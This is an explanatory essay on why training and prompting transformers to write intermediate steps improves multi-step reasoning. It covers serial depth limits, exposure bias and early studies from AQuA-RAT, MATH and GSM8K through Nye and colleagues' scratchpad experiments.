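# Training transformers on intermediate steps, from GPT-2 to the theory of chain of thought

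## How a transformer produces an answer, and what intermediate steps change

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. On many problems that take several steps, such as long sums or working out what a computer program will print, transformers reach the right answer far more often if they write the steps out first. The text between the problem and the final answer is the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought when they are written in ordinary prose. Direct answering means giving the answer without writing any steps first. Researchers have trained models on intermediate steps since about 2017, and theorists later proved results that explain part of the benefit.

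### From text to the next token

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or, often, a single digit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), describes how the model processes them. An input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then transforms the whole sequence. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs one vector per position.

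Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes three vectors from each position's current vector: a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. This lets a position that holds a pronoun draw mostly on the noun the pronoun stands for. The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position's vector separately. In models that generate text, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

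After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating until the answer is complete. This loop is called autoregressive generation.

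### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial computation

Suppose a text lists a few hundred encyclopaedia entries, each of which refers to one other, and the question is which entry a reader reaches by following fifty references from entry 12. One attention layer can look up one reference. Following the references one at a time therefore takes fifty layers, because each lookup depends on the previous result. A parallel machine can work out where two references lead from every entry at once, then four, then eight, and finish in about six rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, while the designers fix the number of layers before training, so it is the same for easy and hard questions.

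Counting layers gives only a rough measure of this limit, since people disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks the network into elementary operations on one or two numbers and measures the longest path in which each operation depends on the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. The bound grows only with the logarithm of sequence length because a network can add n numbers in pairs and finish in about log₂n rounds. Doubling the length of the problem therefore adds only 20 operations to the bound, though it may double the number of steps the problem requires.

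This has not changed much as the field has progressed. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different count and find that no open model that writes out a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. They report that depth has grown slowly in recent years and that developers have added serial computation mainly through longer written reasoning. Some newer designs run the same layers several times within a forward pass. If the number of repetitions is fixed, this raises the limit on serial depth but does not remove it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on model architectures, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. According to press reports from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a related technique. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's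 frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Feeding each token back into the model removes the fixed limit on serial computation. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never from a late layer back to an early one. A written token can carry information back because the last layer produces it and the first layer of the next pass takes it as input. In the encyclopaedia example, the model looks up entry 12, writes "40", looks up entry 40 in the next pass, writes "7", and so on, so following fifty references takes fifty short passes. The total serial computation now grows with the number of tokens the model writes, and it can write more of them for a hard problem. Each token carries little information, however. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector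 behind it held thousands of numbers. Later positions can still use the vectors of earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them.

A model can fail to answer a question directly even when it has enough layers to compute the answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table assigning each of a set of common words a whole number between −99 and 99, then a list of those words, and asked for the sum. When answering directly, none of the models they tried, which had up to a trillion parameters, could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. As the paper points out, a shallow network can in principle add many numbers in parallel, so the models that answered directly had enough layers to add a seventh number, but training had not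 given them weights that did so. Only a proof can show that no setting of the weights would work, and complexity theorists have supplied such proofs by comparing transformers with classes of shallow circuits.

### Training on correct prefixes, testing on the model's own

Training teaches the network to predict the next token of existing text. At each position, the network receives the true text up to that point and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the true next token more probable. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the training text contains a problem, its steps and its answer, the model learns to predict step eight from seven steps that are always correct.

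At test time, the model isn't given the correct steps. It predicts step eight from its own first seven, one of which may be wrong, and it may have seen few texts that continue from such a mistake. This mismatch between training and testing is called exposure bias. Training also scores every token of the sequence, so a comma in the middle of a derivation counts as much as the answer. At test time, the model runs on its own output and only the last token is scored. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) states this second mismatch formally.

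Mistakes compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. It therefore completes twenty steps about 82% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 36% of the time at 95%. The chance of success falls to half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Some people have used this formula to argue that language models can never manage long tasks, while Sinha and colleagues used it to argue that tiny gains in accuracy per step let models complete much longer tasks.

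Both uses assume that errors are independent, with the same probability at each step, and that the model never corrects one. Neither assumption holds well. When Sinha and colleagues gave models one word of their sum at a time and asked for the running total after each, all but the smallest got the first total right almost every time, but even the best had fallen below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that drop would have taken 69 turns. To find out why, they planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Earlier errors therefore make later ones more likely, so pⁿ with the first step's accuracy overestimates how well the models do here.

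By contrast, accuracy held steady in models trained to think at length before each answer, even when every earlier total was wrong. These models recovered from mistakes in previous turns, which they mostly ignored when reasoning about the next one, but this doesn't show that they can recover from a mistake inside the chain of thought itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests that more directly. It took chains that had led to a right answer, corrupted one step, removed the steps after it, and had the model continue. The model repaired the error without prompting in 27% of cases, so recovery within a chain does sometimes happen. The rate may differ for natural mistakes, because the planted errors were cruder than those a model makes on its own.

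Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, raise a different objection to the formula. They argue that only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. Reliability would then depend on a modest number of key decisions and decline much more slowly than pⁿ applied to every token. They acknowledge that they assembled this model from other people's results and have not fitted it to any benchmark. I would not rely on its predicted curves, but they are right that n should count the decisions that matter, which may be far fewer than the tokens.

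*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) identifies a deeper gap in the compounding argument, which assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor that errs only occasionally. The paper presents a task where this assumption fails. A graph has several arms leading out from a central node, and the model must write the path from the centre to a named end. Only the first move is hard, since it requires finding out which arm contains the goal. But teacher forcing reveals the first move when it trains the second, and from then on the model can look up each node from the previous one. The network learns this lookup, which fits nearly all the tokens, and gets almost no useful signal about the first move. It then fails on new graphs of the same kind. Training on correct prefixes can therefore impair a model's ability to learn a plan as well as its ability to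 execute one.

### How steps enter a model

The most direct way to teach a model to produce intermediate steps is fine-tuning, which further trains a model pretrained on general text, using problems with their steps and answers. People may write the steps, or a program may generate them. Because training uses ordinary teacher forcing and the experimenter knows the training data, the results are comparatively easy to interpret.

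Pretraining text also contains intermediate steps, in textbooks, forum answers and worked solutions. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the essayist Gwern suspects that such writing is rare in that text, and that this is why early models tried to answer at once by default. Nobody wrote these examples to train models, and researchers have to change the data deliberately to find out what the examples contribute.

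Prompting changes no weights. The user shows the model a few solved problems with their steps, or asks it to work step by step. Gwern traces the discovery of this technique to July 2020, when early users of GPT-3 found that it failed at simple multiplication but could often be guided through it in a fictional dialogue. A gain from prompting shows that the model had already acquired the ability to use steps in training, but not which part of the training was responsible.

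The last route is to train with a reward. The model writes its own steps, a checker marks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This outcome reward has become central to what the industry calls reasoning models. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this kind of model to mid-2023. Because the model practises on its own output, its training includes its own mistakes, and it can learn to recover from them, which teacher forcing never requires. However, an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the steps can be wrong or even irrelevant. Developers can also combine routes by collecting a model's successful solutions and fine-tuning on them.

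### Four candidate explanations

Researchers repeatedly give four explanations for why intermediate steps help. *Show Your Work*, the scratchpad paper by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), gives three of them. The four explanations are compatible, and most later experiments and theorems bear on at least one.

Intermediate steps allow more serial computation, because each written token adds a forward pass that can build on the result of the last. If this alone explains why steps help, they should matter most on problems that require a long chain of dependent computations, and replacing them with meaningless tokens should not lengthen the chain, since those tokens carry no results forward.

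Written intermediate steps act as an external memory. In a single pass, every partial result has to fit into the network's internal vectors, whereas written results stay in the text, where attention can retrieve them. Gwern describes this as a model without lasting internal state that reuses its own output as working memory. The need for memory is separate from the need for serial depth. In long multiplication, for example, the partial products do not depend on one another, but they must all be stored until the final addition.

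**An easier training signal.** A model trained to answer directly has to learn the whole chain of fifty lookups from the name of the last entry alone. If the steps are written out, it gets fifty separate training targets, each requiring one lookup. This explanation concerns how training finds good weights, not whether they exist. It could therefore account for a benefit even on problems that a single pass is deep enough to solve, and a model might keep some of that benefit after the steps are removed.

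**Rounding to discrete tokens.** A network's internal numbers always contain small errors. Picking a token discards them, much as a digital circuit restores a weak signal to a clean 0 or 1. Latent reasoning skips this rounding because the model feeds its final vector back in without turning it into a token. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) proves that noise too weak to change which token ranks first has no effect on a written chain, however long. For latent reasoning, it derives an expected squared error proportional to (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²), where M is the number of steps and L is a property of the trained network that limits how much one step can amplify a small difference. As M increases, the error grows exponentially if L is above 1 and levels off if L is below 1.

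The theorem about written chains is nearly true by definition, and it assumes that the model always picks the top-ranked token. It also does not cover wrong tokens, which are the errors that pⁿ describes. Rounding removes small errors, but large ones persist unless a later step repairs them.

Experiments give the idea some support. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, injects random noise into the internal states of a small Llama model as it solves school arithmetic problems. A method that writes out some of its steps loses less accuracy than Coconut, which keeps them all in vectors. Zou and colleagues also cite results without added noise. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a written chain of thought scored 42.9%, Coconut 34.1% and direct answering 16.5%. But the written chains averaged 25 tokens and Coconut's runs about 8, so the gap between those two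 methods could come from extra computation as easily as from rounding. On ProsQA, a test that rewards keeping several paths open, Coconut did better, scoring 97.0% against 77.5% for written steps. Writing a token commits the model to one path, which on some problems lowers accuracy more than the noise does.

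## Fine-tuning on written solutions, 2017 to 2021

The earliest studies, from 2017 to 2021, trained models directly on worked solutions. This sometimes multiplied a model's accuracy, sometimes made no difference, and in one well-known case lowered it.

### Algebra problems with rationales

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues built AQuA-RAT, a set of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems. They gathered 34,202 problems like those in graduate admissions tests and paid online workers to write some 70,000 more in the same style. Each problem has five options and a "rationale", a short derivation in prose and algebra that ends in the answer. They kept 250 problems for the final test.

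Transformers had only just appeared, and this study used recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and pass an internal state from each token to the next. The ordinary recurrent networks learned to write a rationale and then choose one of five options. They chose correctly 20.2% to 20.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from random guessing. The simplest network often wrote little more than a sentence stating the answer.

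The model Ling and colleagues designed scored 36.4%. It produced the rationale by writing a hidden program, one instruction at a time, from a set of 22 operations. One operation outputs a word, and others add, divide, take logarithms or count combinations. Ordinary code carried out each operation exactly. To write "120 / 10 = 12", the network had to choose division and the two numbers, and the code calculated the 12. Most of the problems the model solved needed only one or two operations.

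The gap between 20% and 36% mostly reflects the hidden program and its exact arithmetic. It doesn't measure what rationales contribute, since every model in this comparison wrote them. The evidence for the rationales themselves is a remark, without a figure, that the new model could not learn the task without them. It needs them because the dataset contains no programs, and the training procedure has to search for one that produces the right text. A program that leads straight to the answer may be long, and the search rarely finds it, while the next few words of a rationale usually need only one or two instructions. This is an early version of the argument that steps provide an easier training signal.

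Training on answers alone could still work fairly well when data were plentiful. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, generated 2 million questions with bare answers for each of many types of school mathematics. A transformer with 30 million parameters, the adjustable weights of the network, averaged 76% on new questions of the same types. It scored at least 90% on questions that used only addition and subtraction, or only multiplication and division, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four with brackets. Saxton and colleagues suspected that the network had learned shallow methods that work in parallel, and that these methods fail on questions with brackets because solving them requires calculating intermediate values.

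A recurrent network became more accurate when it was allowed to run for up to 16 blank steps before answering. This result does not apply to transformers, because blank steps add serial computation in a recurrent network but not in a transformer.

### GPT-2 on competition mathematics

In March 2021, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues trained models on human-written solutions to much harder problems (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a full solution and a final answer that a program can check. The problems are hard for people too. A computer science doctoral student who disliked mathematics solved 8 out of 20 in an hour, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

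The team worked mainly with GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it on AMPS, a 23-gigabyte collection of mathematics exercises they had assembled, and then on the MATH training problems. Half of the MATH examples gave the problem with its answer, and half gave it with its full solution. A short cue after the problem marked which would follow. The same network could therefore answer directly or write a solution first, depending on the cue, and any difference in accuracy had to come from what it wrote at test time.

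The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9% when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote its own solution first. On 5,000 test problems, that drop amounts to about 80 problems, more than chance would plausibly produce. A version trained only on answers scored 6.3%, so the gain from seeing solutions in training was about 30 problems, which chance could easily produce. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this gain as a relative improvement of 10%, which makes it sound more certain than it is.

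They proposed that the drop came from a snowballing effect, also known as exposure bias, in which a mistake early in the solution causes further mistakes in the text that follows. They did not test this idea, but Sinha and colleagues later showed that such an effect exists by planting wrong totals in their experiments.

Another of their experiments suggests that snowballing was only part of the problem. They trained the 0.7-billion-parameter model to give the final answer when shown part of the human solution, then tested it on prompts of the same form. Even when it had the entire solution except the answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. Some solutions leave a little work for the last line, but in many the answer follows immediately from the preceding text. This model scored 6.4% when answering directly. If it could turn a perfect solution into a right answer only 40% of the time,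 it would have to write perfect solutions to 16% of the problems to match that score, not counting lucky answers. Writing steps could therefore lower its score even if early mistakes never caused later ones.

GPT-2 sometimes reached the correct answer by luck. When asked for the smallest value of an expression in two variables, it wrote a series of false inequalities that ended in 8, the correct answer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are correct.

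Some people now call this experiment the "GPT-2 scratchpad", which conflates two studies. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "scratch space", which lowered accuracy. Nye and colleagues introduced the scratchpad later in 2021, and the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also credits them with it. They used other pretrained transformers, with 2 million to 137 billion parameters, and reported large gains.

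The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4% after training on the AMPS corpus and MATH. A version of GPT-3 with about 13 billion parameters, trained on MATH but not on AMPS, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that AMPS helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in model size. Their results table gives the larger model 5.6%, not 5.2%, but the two models' scores are nearly equal either way.

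The comparison has bigger weaknesses than that discrepancy. The two models came from different families, and the team had set up GPT-2 to read numbers one digit at a time. Training the same model with and without AMPS would have been a cleaner test. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of intermediate steps. AMPS combines over 100,000 exercises with solutions from Khan Academy, a free teaching site, and about 5 million exercises generated by 100 scripts. Only 37 of those scripts write out steps, and the rest give only the final answer. The benefit may have come from practice in mathematics generally.

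### GPT-2 on deduction, without further training

Betz, Richardson and Voigt (2021), in *Thinking Aloud*, asked whether GPT-2 could use steps that nobody had trained it to write. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model small deduction puzzles. In one, Jill is green, anyone green is loud, and anyone loud is guilty. The puzzle also includes a distracting rule that anyone empty is innocent. The model has to decide whether Jill is guilty, not guilty or innocent. They took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, both with and without a passage it had first written about the problem. They tried six ways of getting such a passage, three of which began with two solved examples, some setting out a full proof chain.

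Without the passage, GPT-2 simply favoured whichever adjective appeared most often in the "then" halves of the rules. When the experimenters replaced the "if" halves with irrelevant statements, its accuracy did not change, so it cannot have been linking one rule to the next. When most of the distracting rules pointed to wrong answers, it did worse than the 33% expected from random guessing.

The passages raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points on those misleading problems but lowered it on problems where the crude rule happened to work. The sample proof chains strongly shaped what the model wrote and were among the best methods on the hardest problems, but they did not make the model significantly more accurate overall.

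To find out why the passages helped, Betz and colleagues counted how often the correct adjective appeared in the problem and passage together. The model's confidence in the right answer rose with this count much as it had without a passage. The passages added between 0.35 and 0.7 mentions on average, so GPT-2 was still relying on word counts, which now favoured the right answer more. Some inference must have gone into the passages for them to favour the right answer, but Betz and colleagues still called the final choice "stupid". Roughly half of the passages from one method were a single sentence repeated four times. A model can therefore gain from writing before it answers even when it does not work through what it has written.

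### School word problems with a calculator

In the autumn of 2021, a team at OpenAI obtained a much larger effect from solutions in ordinary prose. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) thought AQuA-RAT too repetitive and its rationales poorly checked, so they paid people to write 8,500 new problems, called GSM8K. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and the writers were told to explain their work as fully as possible. After a second group of workers re-solved the problems, the team estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors.

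Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on these solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained the same model to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2%. The test set has about 1,000 problems, so this fourfold difference is too large to be due to chance.

However, the model that wrote steps had help from a calculator. The team had added marks around many of the calculations in the training solutions. At test time, whenever the model wrote a mark followed by a calculation and an equals sign, the calculator filled in the result instead of the model. A model that answers directly writes no calculations, so it gets no such help. The 15-point gap therefore combines the value of the steps with the value of correct arithmetic, and the paper does not separate them. The calculator probably mattered, since the team added it because their models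 often got calculations wrong.

### Long division from 200 demonstrations

In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) made the steps as small as possible, the opposite extreme from competition solutions. The task was finding the remainder in a division, one of the hardest in the collection by Saxton and colleagues. Saxton and colleagues' transformer had reached just under 40% on it after training on 2 million examples that gave only the answers. Recchia fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, on 200 examples.

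Each example demonstrates long division as a pupil might do it on squared paper, using a grid of 99 by 99 squares. The demonstration is a list of actions in text. A "write" action puts a symbol in a square, and a "look" action names a square and the symbol in it. Short notes in curly brackets record what the demonstrator has worked out. For example, to see whether 16 goes into 18, the demonstrator looks at the first digit of each number, notes that they are equal, looks at the second digits, 6 and 8, and notes that the 8 is larger. Because one division involves many such comparisons, even 200 demonstrations include many examples of each basic operation.

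Recchia trained models on four versions of the demonstrations and tested the best model for each version on 500 new problems:

| Contents of the demonstration | Correct remainders |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.8% |
| Writing | 1.0% |
| Writing and looking | 60.2% |
| Writing, looking and notes | 81.8% |

The demonstrations in the second row contain every figure that a pupil would write down, but they helped no more than bare answers did. They don't show which digits the demonstrator compared or added to get each result, so the model still has to learn this. The "look" actions supply that information, which turns one obscure pattern into several easy ones.

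The grid also helped the model directly, because a script tracked what the model had written in each square during the test. If the model looked at a square and reported the wrong symbol, the script replaced it with the right one. Recchia says this seldom happened, but it could correct a memory error before it spread. The script also gave the model access to early work that no longer fit in the text GPT-Neo can read at once. Only "look" actions trigger the script, so the jump from 1.0% to 60.2% reflects both smaller steps and the script's help. The rise from 60.2% to 81.8% is easier to interpret, because the script was available in both cases and only the notes differed.

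The best model had largely learned the division procedure, and most of its 91 errors came from copying. In 44 cases, it did the whole division correctly and then miscopied the remainder into its final answer. In another 25, it first went wrong when copying the problem onto the grid or copying a number from one part of the grid to another. Only 18 errors began with a wrong comparison or subtraction.

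### Why steps hurt in one study and helped in others

Snowballing alone cannot explain why GPT-2 did worse with steps on MATH, because it can affect any model that continues its own text. Cobbe and colleagues described the same problem, but their model still scored four times as high with steps as without.

Recchia attributes the difference to the size of the steps. A solution in MATH is a few sentences long, and a single line may complete a square and rewrite a complex number in another form. A line in GSM8K usually performs one operation on small numbers, and a line in the division demonstrations may only compare two digits. Writing steps helps if the model is more likely to get them all right and then read off the answer than to get the answer directly. The model is more likely to get a smaller step right, although it has to write more of them. The variety of the problems also matters.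 The 7,500 training solutions in MATH draw on techniques from seven subjects, while the division demonstrations repeat a handful of operations.

This explanation fits the results, and the effect of Recchia's notes supports it, but only for one algorithm. None of these studies varied the size of the steps on a fixed set of word problems. The GSM8K model also had four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and Cobbe and colleagues found that larger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes. Size cannot be essential, though, because Recchia's model was smaller than nearly all of the GPT-2 models that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

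Another difference is that in all three studies with high scores from written steps, a conventional program did part of the work. Code carried out the operations for Ling and colleagues, a calculator did the arithmetic for Cobbe and colleagues, and a script corrected the grid for Recchia. GPT-2 had no such help on MATH. On AQuA-RAT, the ordinary networks that had to produce every number themselves scored no better than chance. These studies leave open how much a model gains from written steps when it has to do all of the work itself, a question that Nye and colleagues took up with scratchpads.

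### Two extrapolations that failed

Two of these papers also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy on MATH would keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. The largest GPT-2 was 15 times the size of the smallest and scored 6.9% instead of 5.4%, a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. Reaching 40% at that rate would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives their estimate of about 10³⁵ parameters. By the same method, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

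*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, June 2022) introduced Minerva, a large general model that Google had trained further on technical text. Without a calculator or other tools, Minerva solved about 50% of MATH and 78.5% of GSM8K, according to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026). Later models scored higher.

Both estimates assumed that only the size of the model would change. Hendrycks and colleagues stated this assumption and called for new methods because growth alone looked hopeless. Their trend line was poorly supported, since it extrapolated a difference of 1.5 points across 26 orders of magnitude. It also came from models that answered directly. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* attributes Minerva's gains largely to prompting for a chain of thought and to choosing among several sampled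 solutions. Fifteen months earlier, writing out the solution had lowered GPT-2's score on the same benchmark by 1.6 points.

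## The scratchpad experiments of 2021 and models trained to trace programs

Nye and colleagues wanted a transformer to carry out algorithms and run programs, which other researchers had been trying to teach neural networks to do for several years. Nye's team gave its models no calculator or correcting script.

### Learning from outputs and learning from traces

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network with about 2.5 million parameters to read a short Python program character by character and write its output. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, so the correct output is 25011. The network was never shown intermediate values in training. Training only on hard programs worked poorly, and moving gradually from easy programs to hard ones was sometimes worse. The best schedule raised the difficulty gradually but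 mixed in hard examples from the start. With it, the network reached 99% per-character accuracy on sums of two nine-digit numbers. However, Zaremba and Sutskever used teacher forcing even in the test, giving the network the correct previous characters, and they warned that it would almost surely do worse if it had to rely on its own predictions.

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) trained a recurrent network on traces instead. A trace is the full sequence of states a program passes through on one input, and these traces also listed the operation to perform at each step. The network added numbers on a grid called a scratch pad, which had one row for each number, one for the carries and one for the answer. At each step, it read only the four cells under its pointers and chose the next operation, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer left. The grid was outside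 the network and held the carries, so the network did not have to remember them.

The system learned to sort lists of 20 digits almost perfectly from eight traces, while a recurrent network trained only on unsorted and sorted lists needed more than 250 examples. But each trace of this sorting method contains hundreds of comparisons, so the difference in training data is smaller than those counts suggest. On addition, the system trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and made no mistakes at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. A plain recurrent network without traces reached just over 2,000 digits when the two numbers were aligned column by column, starting from the right, and it wrote each digit of the answer immediately. Much of the benefit on addition therefore came from putting the relevant digits together at the right moment.

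### Adding 29 and 57

Nye and colleagues moved the scratch pad into the text itself, where an ordinary transformer could use it without any new parts. They put spaces between the digits so that each became a separate token. After the problem "2 9 + 5 7", the model learned to write these lines, with a tag before the first and another after the fourth to mark off the scratchpad:

| Line | What it records |
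|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, no answer digits yet, and a carry of 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so the model writes 6 and carries 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so the model puts 8 before the 6 and carries 0 |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, placed in front of the digits |
| 8 6 | The final answer |

Most of these tokens are copies. In the second line, the model copies "2", "+" and "5", leaves out the 9 and the 7, and writes a comma. The next token, 6, requires arithmetic. Attention has to retrieve the 9, the 7 and the carry of 0 from the line above, and the network has to compute the last digit of their sum. After "C:", it needs the same three digits again to compute the carry, 1. The third line works the same way, with 2, 5 and the new carry.

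A model that answers directly has to write the 8 first, and the 8 depends on the carry from 9 + 7. In an eight-digit sum, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that has passed through every other column. The scratchpad starts from the right, so each carry is already in the text when the model needs it. But every line copies what is left of the problem, so the scratchpad's length grows with the square of the number of digits, and an eight-digit sum takes more than 100 digits of working.

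The researchers fine-tuned pretrained transformers with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, with the steps written out in a scratchpad. They trained a second set of models on the same task without steps. They then tested the models on 10,000 new sums of the same lengths, and on 1,000 each with nine and ten digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads could add numbers of up to eight digits, while the models that answered directly could not, even with 1 billion parameters. On nine and ten digits, the direct models failed completely, but accuracy with the scratchpad rose steadily with model size. Ten digits is only slightly more than eight, and later experiments with small transformers went much further.

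The failure of direct answering here does not show that a transformer cannot add in one pass. Each model trained for 5,000 steps of 32 sums, so it trained on each sum only once or twice. Zaremba and Sutskever's much smaller network got nearly every digit of a nine-digit sum right, although it had easier scoring, a different architecture and a careful schedule of examples.

### Polynomials and artificial programs

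The second task was to evaluate polynomials of degree three or less, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad lists the value of each term on its own line (−7, 7 and 5), followed by the total, 5. These steps are larger than those for addition, since one line may require cubing a number and multiplying the result by a coefficient. A model with 137 billion parameters, given four solved examples in its prompt, answered 8.8% of the problems correctly without steps and 20.1% with them. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials scored 31.8% without steps and 50.7% with them, so fine-tuning helped more than the steps did.

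The next experiment used small artificial Python programs built from while loops, if statements and the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with 400 programs for training and 200 for testing. After fine-tuning, the 137-billion-parameter model solved 20% of the test problems when it answered directly and 41.5% when it first wrote out a trace.

With three examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the scores were 11% and 26.5%, but Nye and colleagues had changed the scoring rule for the second figure. The model was supposed to assign the result to a variable called "output" in the last line. It kept using "v0", the name from inside the function, so it scored roughly zero under the original rule. They accepted a correct value of v0 instead. This is reasonable for testing whether the model can calculate the result, but they chose the rule after seeing the mistakes. The fine-tuned comparison is better evidence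 because it did not need this change.

### Real Python programs

For each program, the prompt gives the source code and a line that calls the function on an input. The trace then alternates between the current values of the variables and the next line of code to run. Suppose a function sets a counter v4 to 2 and doubles its input v0 until the counter reaches 0. If the input is 6, the loop starts with v0 at 6 and v4 at 2. The model writes these values, copies the line that lowers the counter, writes the values again with v4 at 1, copies the doubling line, and writes the values again with v0 at 12. After a second pass through the loop, the counter is 0 and the function returns 24. The trace of this short function covers twelve executed lines because the model has to write out every repetition of the loop.

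To produce a trace like this, the model must keep track of which line runs next and how that line changes the variables. Using traces also removes the need to design a scratchpad by hand for each task, since a Python interpreter can produce the trace of any program that runs.

The real programs came from MBPP, a collection of 1,000 short Python problems, each with a correct solution and three test cases. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and only 212 of the 500 test problems had traces that fitted this limit for all three inputs. Nye and colleagues reported results on those 212 alone. Their figures therefore leave out the longer computations, which is where written steps should matter most. A model solved a task only if it predicted the output correctly for all three inputs:

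| Training data | Direct, tasks | Direct, single inputs | Scratchpad, tasks | Scratchpad, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | 10.3% | 22.0% | 5.1% | 24.6% |
| With 17,000 sampled programs | 5.1% | 12.3% | 17.3% | 35.5% |
| With further trace data | not tested | not tested | 26.6% | 46.0% |

When trained on only the 374 original problems, the model that wrote traces in a scratchpad solved just 11 fewer of the 212 tasks than the model without one, and it got slightly more individual inputs right. It was evidently less consistent, often getting only one or two of a task's three inputs right.

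To get more data, the researchers had the 137-billion-parameter model write 80 programs for each training problem. They ran these programs on the original inputs and kept every one that finished without an error, whether or not it solved the problem. Wrong programs are still good training data for tracing, because the interpreter correctly records what they do. Training on the new programs more than tripled the share of tasks solved with the scratchpad but halved the share solved without it. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

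The last row adds about 670,000 traces of programs submitted to coding competitions and 9 million single-line Python examples, each showing the variables before and after the line runs. Adding only the single-line examples raised the score from 17.3% to 23.4%. Since they contain no chains of steps, that gain must come from more accurate individual steps. No model was trained on this extra data to answer directly, so the gap between 26.6% and 10.3% combines the effects of the scratchpad and of more training data.

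### Training the scratchpad away

A model trained with a scratchpad learns from every token of the working during training and also writes out the steps at test time. Nye and colleagues tried to separate these two effects on addition. They retrained scratchpad models to give the sum directly and compared them with models that had only ever answered directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit.

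This is evidence against one version of the training-signal explanation, in which the benefit remains after the steps are removed. A weaker version is still possible, because the small operations a model learns from the steps may be useful only when the earlier results are available to read. A network that has learned to fetch two digits and a carry from the line above gains little from that skill when there is no such line. The result does not distinguish between the other three explanations, because removing the scratchpad removes serial computation, external memory and rounding together.

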